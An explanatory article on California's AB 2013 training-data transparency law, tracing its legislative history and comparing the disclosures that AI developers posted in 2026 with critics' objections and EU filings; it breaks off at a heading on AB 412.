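# Training-data disclosures by AI developers under California's AB 2013

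## What the law requires and how its wording was settled, 2024 and 2025

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), the Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, is a California law that requires developers of generative AI for the public to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they trained it on. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law consists of two short sections of the state's Civil Code. Section 3110 defines terms, and section 3111 sets out the duty to publish and lists 12 items to cover. The law does not define "high-level summary", and the best guide to what legislators meant by it is the record of how they arrived at the phrase.

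### Why outsiders wanted the information

Training data is the material (text, images, sound, video) from which a model learns. During training, the model adjusts its internal connections to represent the data better, so every item has some influence on the whole model. Legislative staff explained this to the bill's first committee in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), and added that developers could not remove an item from a trained model without retraining the model from scratch. Developers had also become secretive about their training data. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built its dataset, citing competition and safety, as staff recounted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024).

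Copyright was one concern. Staff of both committees relied on a New York Times investigation, which found that people at Meta had discussed gathering copyrighted work even if it meant lawsuits, and that OpenAI and Google had transcribed YouTube videos for the text. On privacy, the advocacy group Oakland Privacy pointed to Clearview AI, which had built a database of almost 20 billion images by scraping social media sites against their policies. The California Labor Federation was concerned about biased data in systems that help decide whom to hire. Another concern was illegal material. The Stanford Internet Observatory had found 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset commonly used to train image models.

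The bill's author, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, argued that consumers who knew what had gone into a system could decide whether to trust it, compare it with rivals, or guard against its weak spots. She singled out synthetic data, which is data generated by a computer system, often another AI model. Assembly staff explained that a model trained on model output can amplify its errors with each round until the results are useless, a failure known as model collapse.

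### Who must publish, and when

The law as signed (archived in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024)) defines a developer as a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. Corporate affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as members of the public, so the law does not cover a tool that a company builds only for its affiliates. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. Retraining and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of data) can both qualify.

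AB 2013 requires developers to publish documentation of the training data for any generative AI system or service released on or after 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, whether or not they pay. Developers had until 1 January 2026 to post it on their websites. After that date, they must post it before releasing each new system, or each substantial modification of an existing one, to the public. The law sets no threshold of risk or size. The law firm Jones Day, in *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models*, contrasts this with Colorado's AI Act and the European Union's, which single out high-risk systems.

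Three kinds of system are exempt:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as tools that detect security incidents or fraud;
- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace;
- systems for national security, military or defense purposes that only a federal entity can use.

The word "public" leaves some cases unclear. In the legal commentary *Scouting the battlefield*, Haas (2025) thinks a consumer chatbot is clearly covered and that a business using a model only for its own finance or personnel work is probably not a developer. Haas also imagines an insurer whose staff use a model to summarize a claim file and then decide the claim from the summary. The customer never uses the system but is affected by it a good deal, and Haas leaves it to the courts to decide whether the law applies.

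### The 12 items

Section 3111(a) lists what the summary has to include.

| Item | What the developer must disclose | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the datasets came from, or who owns them | Description |
| 2 | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose | Description |
| 3 | How many data points they contain | Number; general ranges allowed, and estimates for datasets that keep changing |
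| 4 | What types of data points they contain: the labels used, or general characteristics if there are no labels | Description |
| 5 | Whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are wholly in the public domain | Yes or no |
| 6 | Whether the developer bought or licensed them | Yes or no |
| 7 | Whether they contain personal information | Yes or no |
| 8 | Whether they contain aggregate consumer information | Yes or no |
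| 9 | Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise changed them, and for what purpose | Yes or no, plus the purpose |
| 10 | The period over which the data was collected, with a notice if collection continues | Dates |
| 11 | When the developer first used the datasets | Dates |
| 12 | Whether development involved generating synthetic data | Yes or no; an explanation is optional |

For half of the items, then, the developer must state whether something is true of the data. Some of the answers are fairly predictable. Item 7 takes its definition of personal information from California privacy law, which includes names, email addresses, browsing history and much else. It is hard to see how a model trained on a large part of the web could avoid all of it, so a reader learns very little from a bare "yes". Item 8 covers aggregate consumer information, which is information about groups of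 consumers with individual identities removed.

"Data" seems to have a wide meaning. The law firm Goodwin (2025) infers from the reference to copyright that it covers any item used in training, including creative works, since US law gives no copyright in bare data points. Section 3110 does not define a data point, however, so developers can argue for counting documents, images or tokens (the short chunks of text, often parts of words, in which the industry measures text data). Two developers may therefore answer item 3 honestly but give figures that are not comparable.

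### From introduction to signing

Irwin introduced the bill on 31 January 2024. The first version, on LegiScan's *CA AB2013* (2024), was much shorter than the final law and in some ways much tougher. It applied to every kind of AI and called for "a description of each dataset", with five facts about each: its source or owner, the categories of data in it, when the data was collected, when the developer first and last used it, and whether the developer had bought it, licensed it or found it in the public domain. Developers would also have had to disclose any use of synthetic data.

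In April she expanded the bill. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), which collects every version of the bill with its votes and analyses, shows that the 22 April version would have required developers to disclose eleven facts about each dataset, including the number of data points, sample values, and a description of any cleaning. A developer that had merged several datasets would have had to make the disclosures for each original dataset. The amendment also extended the duty to every later release.

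Industry objected mainly that the bill would expose trade secrets. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the choice of data for a particular model "is itself proprietary", as San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate* reported. The Chamber, writing for a coalition that included bankers, insurers and software companies, also doubted that disclosure would help buyers much, because they cannot judge how well a model will perform a given task from knowing what it was trained on. It wanted the bill to cover only high-risk AI, define "developer" more narrowly, exempt systems already in use, and expressly bar private lawsuits.

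Committee staff were not persuaded by most of these objections. They called the definition of developer "broad, but not vague". They saw no reason for a consumer-protection bill to exclude products consumers already had, though they conceded that developers might have no record of when they first and last used an old dataset. The final text requires only the date of first use. Staff also saw no need for the bill to state that private suits were forbidden.

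Committee staff did, however, make a concession on trade secrets. They reasoned that each fact about a dataset might be harmless on its own, but that the combination could let a competitor infer precisely what data a developer had used. They therefore proposed replacing "description of each dataset" with "high-level summary of the datasets". The committee approved the bill with that change on 30 April, by 8 votes to 1, and the full Assembly passed it on 20 May, by 56 to 8.

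The argument over secrecy continued in the Senate. *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, published by the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), an advocacy group that backed the bill, includes testimony from a witness who supported it. The witness said that citizens knew more about the contents of a pack of gum than about AI models, and asked why an industry so protective of its training data announced every licensing deal so loudly. The question is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the Chamber's point, which concerned the whole selection of data. A press release about one deal reveals only one source, which the company chooses. A better answer was that the bill did not cover training methods.

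Amendments of 17 June let developers give the number of data points in general ranges, dropped the rule about merged datasets, and added the exemptions for aircraft and defense. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies still complained that the definition of AI was broad enough to cover rudimentary prediction models. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10 to 1 on 25 June.

Further amendments on 19 August narrowed the bill from all AI to generative AI, set the 2022 cut-off and dropped sample values from the required disclosures. Developers now had to disclose only "whether there was any" cleaning or processing, and its purpose, instead of "a description of" it. The Senate's list of opponents shrank from eleven organizations in June, several of them insurance and banking groups, to three by 20 August: TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association.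 Presumably the financial firms had cared mostly about their predictive models, which the bill no longer covered.

One August change made the bill stricter by removing an allowance for older systems. The June version had let developers of systems available before 2025 rely on information "reasonably available" to them and, if they could find none, describe how they had searched. Under the final law, a developer of a 2022 model owes the same summary as a developer of a new one. The law firm Perkins Coie warned in *AB 2013* that compiling this summary could take substantial time where nobody had kept the data or documented it well.

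The Senate passed the bill on 26 August without a vote against, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day, 75 to 0. The staff analysis for the Assembly vote lists, among those changes, a limit that applies the disclosure duty only to a system's "original developers", even where a third party later fine-tunes it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a critique of disclosure rules, repeats the point, but the enacted text has no such limit. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use is still a developer, and both Haas and Perkins Coie read the law as reaching companies that retrain other people's models. The text does support a narrower rule that the original developer need not account for data somebody else added later, because the duty concerns data "used by the developer".

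The Legislature amended section 3111 once more before it took effect, through AB 1170 of 2025. This was the annual "maintenance of the codes" bill, which allowed only nonsubstantive changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1170* (2025). The new section, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35* (2025), only drops the word "be" from the 2024 phrase "including, but not be limited to". The 12 items, the deadlines and the exemptions are the same.

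### What the text leaves open

Haas considers how much detail a "high-level" summary requires to be perhaps the most important question about the law. A developer could argue that one collective summary of all its data is enough, since legislators replaced "each dataset" with "the datasets". On that view, a list of sources would satisfy item 1 without showing who supplied what, and a developer that bought its data through a broker might name only the broker. For item 5, a developer could say only that some of the data is under copyright. California courts don't look to legislative history when the words of a statute are clear, and Haas expects developers to argue that these words are clear.

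But a summary of that kind would hardly serve the law's purpose. The 12 items are also a minimum, since the list opens with "including, but not limited to". Chamber of Progress had opposed that phrase because it left companies unsure what else they had to disclose and plaintiffs could use it to demand more. Haas thinks courts are at least as likely to favor disclosure as not. The April analysis suggests a requirement somewhere in between. Staff wanted to stop competitors from working out the precise data in a model. That is a good reason to withhold a full inventory but a rather poor one to withhold the names of the main sources, which the committee kept on the list.

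The law is also unclear about which datasets count. Section 3111 opens by referring to data used "to train" a system, which the law defines to include testing, validating and fine-tuning it, but the required summary must cover datasets used in the system's "development". Haas points out that "development" could be broader and include data used in earlier iterations but not in the model the public uses.

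The law also sets no rules on the format of the disclosures. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, warned in April 2024 that without some such rules the disclosures might be so technical as to be "virtually useless" to anyone but a trained engineer, but the committee proposed none.

The Chamber also failed to get a clause protecting trade secrets, an omission that Perkins Coie calls unusual. Developers with trade secrets must instead rely on the vagueness of "high-level", which gives them a strong reason to interpret the term loosely. The law sets no penalty for interpreting it too loosely, but Assembly staff expected enforcement through the state's general Unfair Competition Law.

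## What each developer posted from January 2026

Many AI companies seemed to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish first and would probably follow their example, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Both companies' disclosures were very general. They named no datasets and described the data only by broad category, such as public web content, data from outside partners and synthetic data.

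### Who had posted by mid-January

Goodwin was not quite right in writing on 16 January 2026 that other developers had yet to publish anything in response to the law. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), which covers all 12 items, is dated 22 December 2025. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, posted a disclosure on 30 December, one day after it sued to block the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Shen and colleagues, also writing in January, name Google as another developer that had published a statement, which is on Google's Transparency Report website. Google may have posted it in the second half of the month, or Goodwin may have overlooked it.

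The posting date of OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is harder to establish because the page shows only the number of days since its last update. That number was 13 in the June 2026 version and 17 in the August version, which means the page was marked as updated between them, but the text is identical. The passages quoted in January by Goodwin and by Shen and colleagues also have the same wording, so OpenAI has probably changed nothing important since then.

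### OpenAI's summary, item by item

OpenAI's summary is less than 300 words long and has no headings or numbering, so a reader has to match its sentences to the law's 12 items. The result looks like this:

| Item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users, and data from human trainers and researchers; no names |
| 2. Purpose | To help its systems "better understand human language and the world" |
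| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content; nothing on labels |
| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain; nothing on trademarks or patents |
| 6. Purchase or license | No direct answer |
| 7. Personal information | Some data "may include" it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it |
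| 9. Cleaning or processing | Yes, to improve "performance and accuracy" |
| 10. Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. First use | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI gives a plain yes to two of the six yes-or-no items, on processing and synthetic data, and answers "may" to three. On purchase and licensing, it mentions only "data that we partner with third parties to access". Such a partnership presumably involves a license or a payment, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Goodwin points out that OpenAI also doesn't explain how it collects its public data.

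OpenAI gives the size of its training data as "trillions" of tokens, which could mean two trillion or 900 trillion. This total combines text, images, sound and video, so the summary doesn't show how much of each OpenAI used.

The dates are more definite. OpenAI says that it began collecting data in about 2018 and is still collecting it, which is all that item 10 requires. It gives 2021 as the year of first use, although it had already trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but 2021 is presumably the year of first use for the systems that AB 2013 covers, which are those released since the start of 2022.

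The summary covers all of OpenAI's systems. It names only one product, ChatGPT, in a sentence telling users that they can ask to keep certain personal information out of its responses. Users can also opt out of having their content used for training. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models. The summary is so general that OpenAI can reuse it unchanged for each new model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, described the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so".

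### Anthropic's longer document

Anthropic's *Training Data Documentation Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111 (AB 2013)* goes through the items one by one and gives some explanation of each. Shen and colleagues consider it more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, attacks the document at length but concedes that it is longer than OpenAI's and xAI's and, on many measures, more detailed. He also notes that the PDF's title still begins with "DRAFT".

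Anthropic collects public internet content with a general-purpose web crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. It also gets data from third parties "through commercial arrangements", from data-labeling services and from users who have opted in, and it generates some data itself. The mention of commercial arrangements comes closer to disclosing whether data was bought or licensed than anything in OpenAI's summary.

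For size, Anthropic gives "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Taken literally, that is about a thousandth of OpenAI's figure, and Johnston thinks it is far too low. Anthropic then lists four types of data:

- text;
- images;
- human preference data, which normally means people's judgments about which of several model answers is best;
- safety and adversarial data, which would include attempts to provoke a model into harmful behavior.

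Neither audio nor video is on this list, despite the "multimedia content" in the size estimate.

Anthropic writes that its data, in line with standard industry practice, "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights", along with some content in the public domain. Goodwin attributes both companies' vagueness about copyright to the difficulty of checking the rights in data that comes from third parties or open-source collections. That difficulty justifies doubt about a particular file more than it justifies writing "may" about a whole crawl of the web, since US copyright covers almost anything original that people write there.

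Anthropic says more about privacy. It writes that personal information is "incidentally" present in data from the internet and serves only to help models learn and respond to language. It says that aggregate consumer information may be present if it appears in web content or acquired datasets, and that it does not use this information to identify or target individuals. The company also describes tools that obscure sensitive data, and later training that reduces how much personal information a model outputs. The statute does not require any of this explanation, and Goodwin suspects that Anthropic included it to avoid wider scrutiny from privacy and consumer-protection authorities.

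Anthropic writes in its AB 2013 document that the collection period for public data "varies by model version" and refers readers to each model's card, while collection from its other sources is ongoing. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and found no collection period. He also found no date of first use in the card or the AB 2013 document. Anthropic's website has a short entry for each model, but the entries use similarly broad categories. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, lists public information from the internet, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models.

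### Google and xAI

Google posted one brief statement for all of its generative AI services, which Shen and colleagues describe as ranging from Ads, Pixel and Search to YouTube and Gemini. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code refers in the singular to the "system or service" whose training data the developer must document. Covering every service in one statement makes it especially hard to explain well how the datasets further the intended purpose, as the law requires, because a dataset that helps an advertising tool write slogans may have little to do with one that helps a phone edit photographs.

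Google discloses a little more than OpenAI about intellectual property. It says that its datasets may include or refer to material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and that it uses them "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". The second phrase probably refers to fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Google's wording indicates that it has licenses for some of its data and relies on its legal rights for the rest, but Google does not disclose how much of the data is in each group.

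Google states, without the qualifier "may", that some of its datasets "also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". This is firmer than OpenAI's wording, but "and/or" combines two of the law's items. The sentence would be true if the data contained only one of the two kinds, so strictly speaking it confirms neither.

Sources differ on which document xAI posted as its AB 2013 disclosure. In a footnote to its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, xAI said it had made a "high-level, limited disclosure" as a precaution, and cited its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of 30 December 2025. Judging by its title, the framework is a general policy on advanced AI, not a summary of training data. Johnston reproduces a separate xAI document and labels it the company's AB 2013 disclosure. Most likely, xAI posted both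 at about the same time and its lawyers cited the wrong one. The judge treated the disclosure of 30 December as partial compliance with the law.

In the motion, xAI told the court that its disclosure revealed no trade secrets, but it also claimed as trade secrets the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. If both statements are true, the disclosure can't contain much on items 1, 3 or 9. Johnston found it about as vague as OpenAI's. xAI has since published a rough size for one model's training data in a separate document for the European Union. In *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), it ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

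### Smaller developers

Inflection AI, which makes conversational language models, wrote one of the more direct statements, with a numbered heading for each of the 12 items. The company lists public, licensed and proprietary datasets. The proprietary ones include data it commissioned and "synthetic distilled data", which is probably text that one model generated to train another. The company says the data sometimes includes users' voice recordings. It also describes its labels, which mark qualities such as "friendly or positive", as item 4 requires.

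Inflection AI lists five kinds of data processing, including removing duplicates and filtering for quality. It also volunteers its reasons for using synthetic data, which include filling gaps in its other data and teaching models to reason and use tools. It is the only developer here to answer no to an item, saying that to its knowledge its datasets contain no aggregate consumer information, although some "may incidentally be included".

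The company says it began collecting and using training data in 2022, the year it started, and is still collecting data for later training. Its task was easier than OpenAI's because it had no older datasets to trace.

QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, posted its disclosure, *AI Models and Training Data*, as questions and answers in its online help center. Most of the questions follow the statute closely. The company answers the one on intellectual property, *Does your training data include any data protected by copyright*, by saying that the public and open-source datasets it has used "may include some protected text" and that other developers train on the same datasets. It also uses text in the public domain and text under Creative Commons licenses, which let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. QuillBot acknowledges in its answer on aggregate consumer information that it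 trains on user data as well as public text.

The duty to publish applies to each new release. For example, Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, released Inkling, its first open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run), on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The model card links to a page of "Training Data Documentation". The programmer Willison read that page the next day and found "almost nothing of interest in it" (*67 posts tagged “training-data”*).

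Thinking Machines wrote that it used content from the open internet and public data repositories, and obtained "certain datasets" from third parties. It added that some of the content is in the public domain and some "may be subject to intellectual property protection". Willison picked out the two paragraphs containing these statements as the best summary, but they could describe almost any large model. As Goodwin had predicted, they are close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had written in January.

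### How the answers compare

Anyone who can read a privacy policy can read these disclosures, although Oakland Privacy had feared in 2024 that they would be too technical for ordinary readers. They are much harder to compare, especially on size, because the law doesn't define "data point". OpenAI referred to trillions of tokens and Anthropic to billions, while Inflection AI estimated "4 to 5 petabytes" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At roughly four characters per token, 4 petabytes of plain text would be about a thousand trillion tokens.

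That is more than 20 times the 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video that Willison says Thinking Machines used to train Inkling. Inflection AI describes its data as mostly text, so its figure probably covers everything it collected before filtering. The company also says it may use "thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples" from each dataset, but it doesn't give the number of datasets, so readers can't calculate a total from that either.

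Developers can publish much more when they want to. In June 2026 Microsoft released a technical paper on its model MAI-Thinking-1, which it did not write for AB 2013. In the passages that Willison quotes, Microsoft reports that it crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and cut them to 794 billion, partly by blocking adult and piracy sites. It also removed sites with large amounts of AI-generated text. It reports keeping another 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. So at least one large company does not consider the size of its web data or an outline of its filtering too secret to publish. The same facts about xAI might still be valuable to a rival, because xAI's choice of data could be more unusual.

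The answers on personal and consumer information are the most alike. Anthropic, Inflection AI and QuillBot all use the word "incidentally". The word describes the developer's intent, not whether the information is present, so a reader can reasonably take most of these answers to mean that the training data includes such information.

The table compares four of the disclosures. Google's column contains dashes because Shen and colleagues quote only the lines about intellectual property and personal data from its statement.

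| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By mid-January 2026 | By mid-January 2026 | January 2026 or earlier | 22 December 2025 |
| Scope | All its systems | Claude models | All its generative AI services | Its large language models |
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers | Web crawler, third parties, labeling services, users who opted in | — | Public, licensed and proprietary datasets |
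| Size | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens | — | 4 to 5 petabytes |
| Copyright | Some data "may be" under copyright | Data "may include" protected material | Data "may include" protected material | Some data "may be" protected |
| Licensing | Mentions partners, but not purchase or licensing | "Commercial arrangements" with third parties | "Applicable licenses", or use "pursuant to law" | Yes, for some datasets |
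| Personal information | "May" be present | Present "incidentally" | Personal or aggregate consumer information, or both | "May incidentally" be present |
| Collection dates | From about 2018, ongoing | Refers to model cards for public data; otherwise ongoing | — | From 2022, ongoing |
| First use | 2021 | None given | — | 2022 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | — | Yes, with reasons |

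## What critics found missing

An author can't learn from any of these statements whether a company trained on her book. OpenAI says that some of its data "may be protected by copyright", which is too general to settle this. Shen and colleagues at Stanford argue that the law itself requires the wrong kind of information to answer her question.

### What a description can settle

Shen and colleagues sort transparency by what an outsider receives. At the lower level, developers only describe their data. They may describe its contents, such as its size and how they cleaned it, or its supply chain, such as who collected, licensed and labeled it. At the higher level, they give some access to the data itself:

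- with membership access, an outsider submits a work and learns whether it is in the dataset;
- with subset access, an outsider sees a part or a sample;
- with full access, an outsider sees everything.

All 12 of AB 2013's items belong to the lower level. The author needs membership access, as does anyone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their name or photograph, but Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires it. They call this mismatch between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires the "specification gap".

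The author could question the model instead, but its answers would prove little. A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. It can also produce a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data, by combining fragments of other texts. Even the result of searching the data depends on what counts as a match, since a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. If the courts decide that training is fair use, proof that a company used her book won't protect her.

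The paper perhaps understates how useful descriptions can be. Item 1 requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets. If a developer named a public collection of books, an author could check whether it included hers. If it did, she would at least know that the developer had obtained a copy. The disclosures don't tell her this partly because the companies named so few of their sources.

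Shen and colleagues also describe an "enforcement gap" and cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped random checks. AI disclosures are harder to check, because nobody can confirm the size of a dataset by examining the finished model. A developer that discloses honestly also gives evidence to people who might sue it over copyright or privacy, so it may be rational for the developer to risk breaking the disclosure law.

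Finally, critics describe an "impact gap", meaning that accurate disclosures may change nothing. Consumers can't choose a model whose developer has better data practices if every good model was trained on the same web data. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the law's purpose. After the United States made sesame a labeled allergen, more foods listed sesame, since companies are less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. The word "may" in the AI disclosures has much the same effect, because a developer that says it "may" have used every kind of data is never wrong.

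The paper recommends a standard format, one clear aim for each disclosure, and support for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the results for everyone else.

### Johnston's case against Anthropic

Johnston examined Anthropic's document and concluded that it met neither the spirit of AB 2013 nor its minimum requirements. He also criticizes the law itself for focusing on the dates when developers first used their data rather than on whether the data contains child sexual abuse material or information about biological weapons. He is fairly sympathetic to the industry's fair-use argument.

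Johnston thinks Anthropic's "billions of tokens" is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, and compares it with the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024. That comparison supports a gap of a little over four orders of magnitude if "billions" means one billion, but only about two if it means 100 billion. A gap of six orders would require at least 1,000 trillion tokens. Johnston is probably right that the answer misleads, since most readers would take "billions" to mean less than a trillion, but he overstates by how much. Anthropic could reply that the statute allows "general ranges" and that 15 trillion is literally 15,000 billion, though a range normally has a top and a bottom.

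One critic's strongest point is that the collection period for public data and the date of first use are both missing. The law asks for a "high-level" summary, which is a good defense for a rough date but not for a missing one, since the summary must include all 12 items. OpenAI answered item 11, the date of first use, with a single year.

Anthropic wrote only that its data may include aggregate consumer information if its sources do, which Johnston rightly calls trivially true. The statute requires developers to say whether their datasets include such information. Nobody can inspect every document in a web crawl, but Anthropic could have answered yes without doing so, because published survey results about groups of consumers are all over the web.

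**Books.** Johnston objects that Anthropic's AB 2013 document mentions neither the pirated books nor the scanned print books in the company's library. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a federal court found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it switched to buying millions of print books, cutting them up and scanning them. The judge held that the training and the scanning were fair use but the piracy was not, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.

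Anthropic can partly answer the criticism about scanned books. In a separate notice about how it trains its models, it writes that the third-party datasets it purchases or otherwise obtains may include "physical texts". It could argue that the law requires documentation on its website but doesn't insist on a single page. But if Anthropic could mention paper sources in that notice without harm, it could have done so in its AB 2013 document.

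The complaint about pirated books holds only if pirated copies were used to develop a model that AB 2013 covers, and Johnston doesn't establish that they were. The law covers datasets used to develop systems released since 2022, and Anthropic trained on some of the books it had copied but only kept others. If pirated copies did go into a covered model, the fact that the law requires only a "high-level" summary is a poor excuse for omitting them, because a pirate library is a source under item 1 and item 6 requires the developer to say whether it bought or licensed its data.

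Anthropic's training notice gives "image or video" as examples of what its crawler collects, but its AB 2013 list of data types includes images and leaves out video. The list also omits audio, although Claude has a voice mode. The audio omission proves little because, as Johnston concedes, the voice could come from another company's software.

### Did an AI write it?

Johnston also claims that Anthropic's disclosure is itself AI-generated. He ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and Pangram classed all of it as AI-generated. Pangram's makers claim it wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 human-written texts, and Johnston concludes from this that there is about a 99.99% chance that an AI wrote the document.

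That doesn't follow. The 1 in 10,000 is the chance that Pangram flags a text if a person wrote it. Johnston needs the chance that an AI wrote a text if Pangram flags it, which also depends on how common AI-written texts are and how many of them Pangram catches. Suppose that it catches half of them and that somebody tests 10 million documents:

| Share written by AI | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text is AI-written |
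|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,500,000 | 500 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 999 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

The top row is presumably closest to the truth for a company that makes Claude, so Johnston may well be right. But the error rate could be higher for legal text that closely follows a statute. If it were 1 in 100, the figure in the top row would fall to 98%.

Johnston's other evidence is mixed. The layout resembles documents that Claude produces. Claude also wrote near-identical phrases when he asked it for a deliberately vague policy based on the statute, but anyone paraphrasing the same 12 items would repeat some wording. The PDF's title includes the letters "ACP", which he guesses might stand for Agent Communication Protocol. Lawyers use the same letters for attorney-client privilege, which seems more likely and would mean that a lawyer had at least handled the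 draft. AB 2013 doesn't regulate who or what drafts a disclosure, so the missing dates would be just as much of a problem if a person had left them out.

### The same companies on a European form

The EU's AI Act provides a test of any claim by developers that they can't disclose more without giving away secrets. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a fixed European Commission template, which has three size bands for each type of data and questions about six kinds of source. Three companies that had posted California disclosures filled it in between July and September 2026: Google in *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), xAI in its summary for Grok 4.5, and OpenAI in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

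Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* is the table's source for the size bands and the count of answers, but only for Google. The top band means more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | GPT-6 Astra and later releases in its "lifecycle" | Gemini 3 Pro family | Grok 4.5 |
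| Size | Top band for all four types | Top band for all four types | Top band for all four types |
| Six source questions | Yes to five, "Other" for licensed data | Answered three | Yes to all six |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | None | None |
| Main web domains | Types of site only | Types of site only | Types of site only |
| Crawl period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Only a knowledge cut-off, January 2025 | January 2024 to June 2026 |

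OpenAI disclosed far more in its EU summary than in California. Its California page gives only "trillions of tokens" for all its data, while the EU summary gives a minimum amount for each type. The summary also names one dataset and the models that generated synthetic data, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But OpenAI is still as evasive about licensing. It ticked "Other" and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to private content.

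xAI gave a plain yes to the licensing question, for text and images. It has told a court that the sizes and sources of its datasets are trade secrets, and could argue that these broad answers reveal neither. That is probably true, but California also accepts general ranges. Google's California statement, in the lines that Shen and colleagues quote, covers only intellectual property and personal data. On the European form, Google adds that it trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps.

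The European template also has weaknesses. Its top band for text has no upper limit, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Maynard compared 11 entries and found six in the top band and five in the middle. The top band included both Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion parameters. Only one developer, the image-model maker Bria, gave exact limits, which were up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images.

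Companies also avoid questions on the form. All three described kinds of website without naming one when asked to summarize the most relevant domain names they had crawled. OpenAI and xAI listed almost the same categories in the same order, ending with "region-specific portals". The author could look for her own website in Common Crawl, but she still couldn't find out about her book. Maynard reports that 38 organizations of creators and rightsholders have complained that the EU's rules don't give them enough information to exercise their rights.

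The template also omits some of what California asks for, namely whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information and when the developer first used the data. Its main advantage is that all developers answer the same questions in the same order, so an empty or evasive answer is easy to see.

### One page for every release

Developers must publish again with each release, but OpenAI relies on one general page. Its European filings show how much can change between models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), dated 30 July, has nearly the same wording as the GPT-6 Astra summary dated five weeks later. The facts that differ are the amount of video (a lower band for GPT-5.2), the models that generated the synthetic data, and the dates.

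OpenAI gives a crawl period that starts in about 2018 for GPT-5.2, as its California page does, and in March 2013 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI didn't exist until 2015, so the oldest material must come from someone else's crawl, perhaps Common Crawl's. The California page still listed 2018 in August. Unless OpenAI changed it before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, its answer to item 10 was about five years off for that model.

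Section 3111 doesn't forbid reusing a page. A developer could reasonably claim to comply if it confirmed before each release that every answer was still true of the new system. But a page covering all systems can be true of them collectively without describing any one of them. The European filings have a milder form of this problem. Google's single summary covers models from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash and gives one cut-off date for all of them.

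### AB 412, the bill to let authors ask

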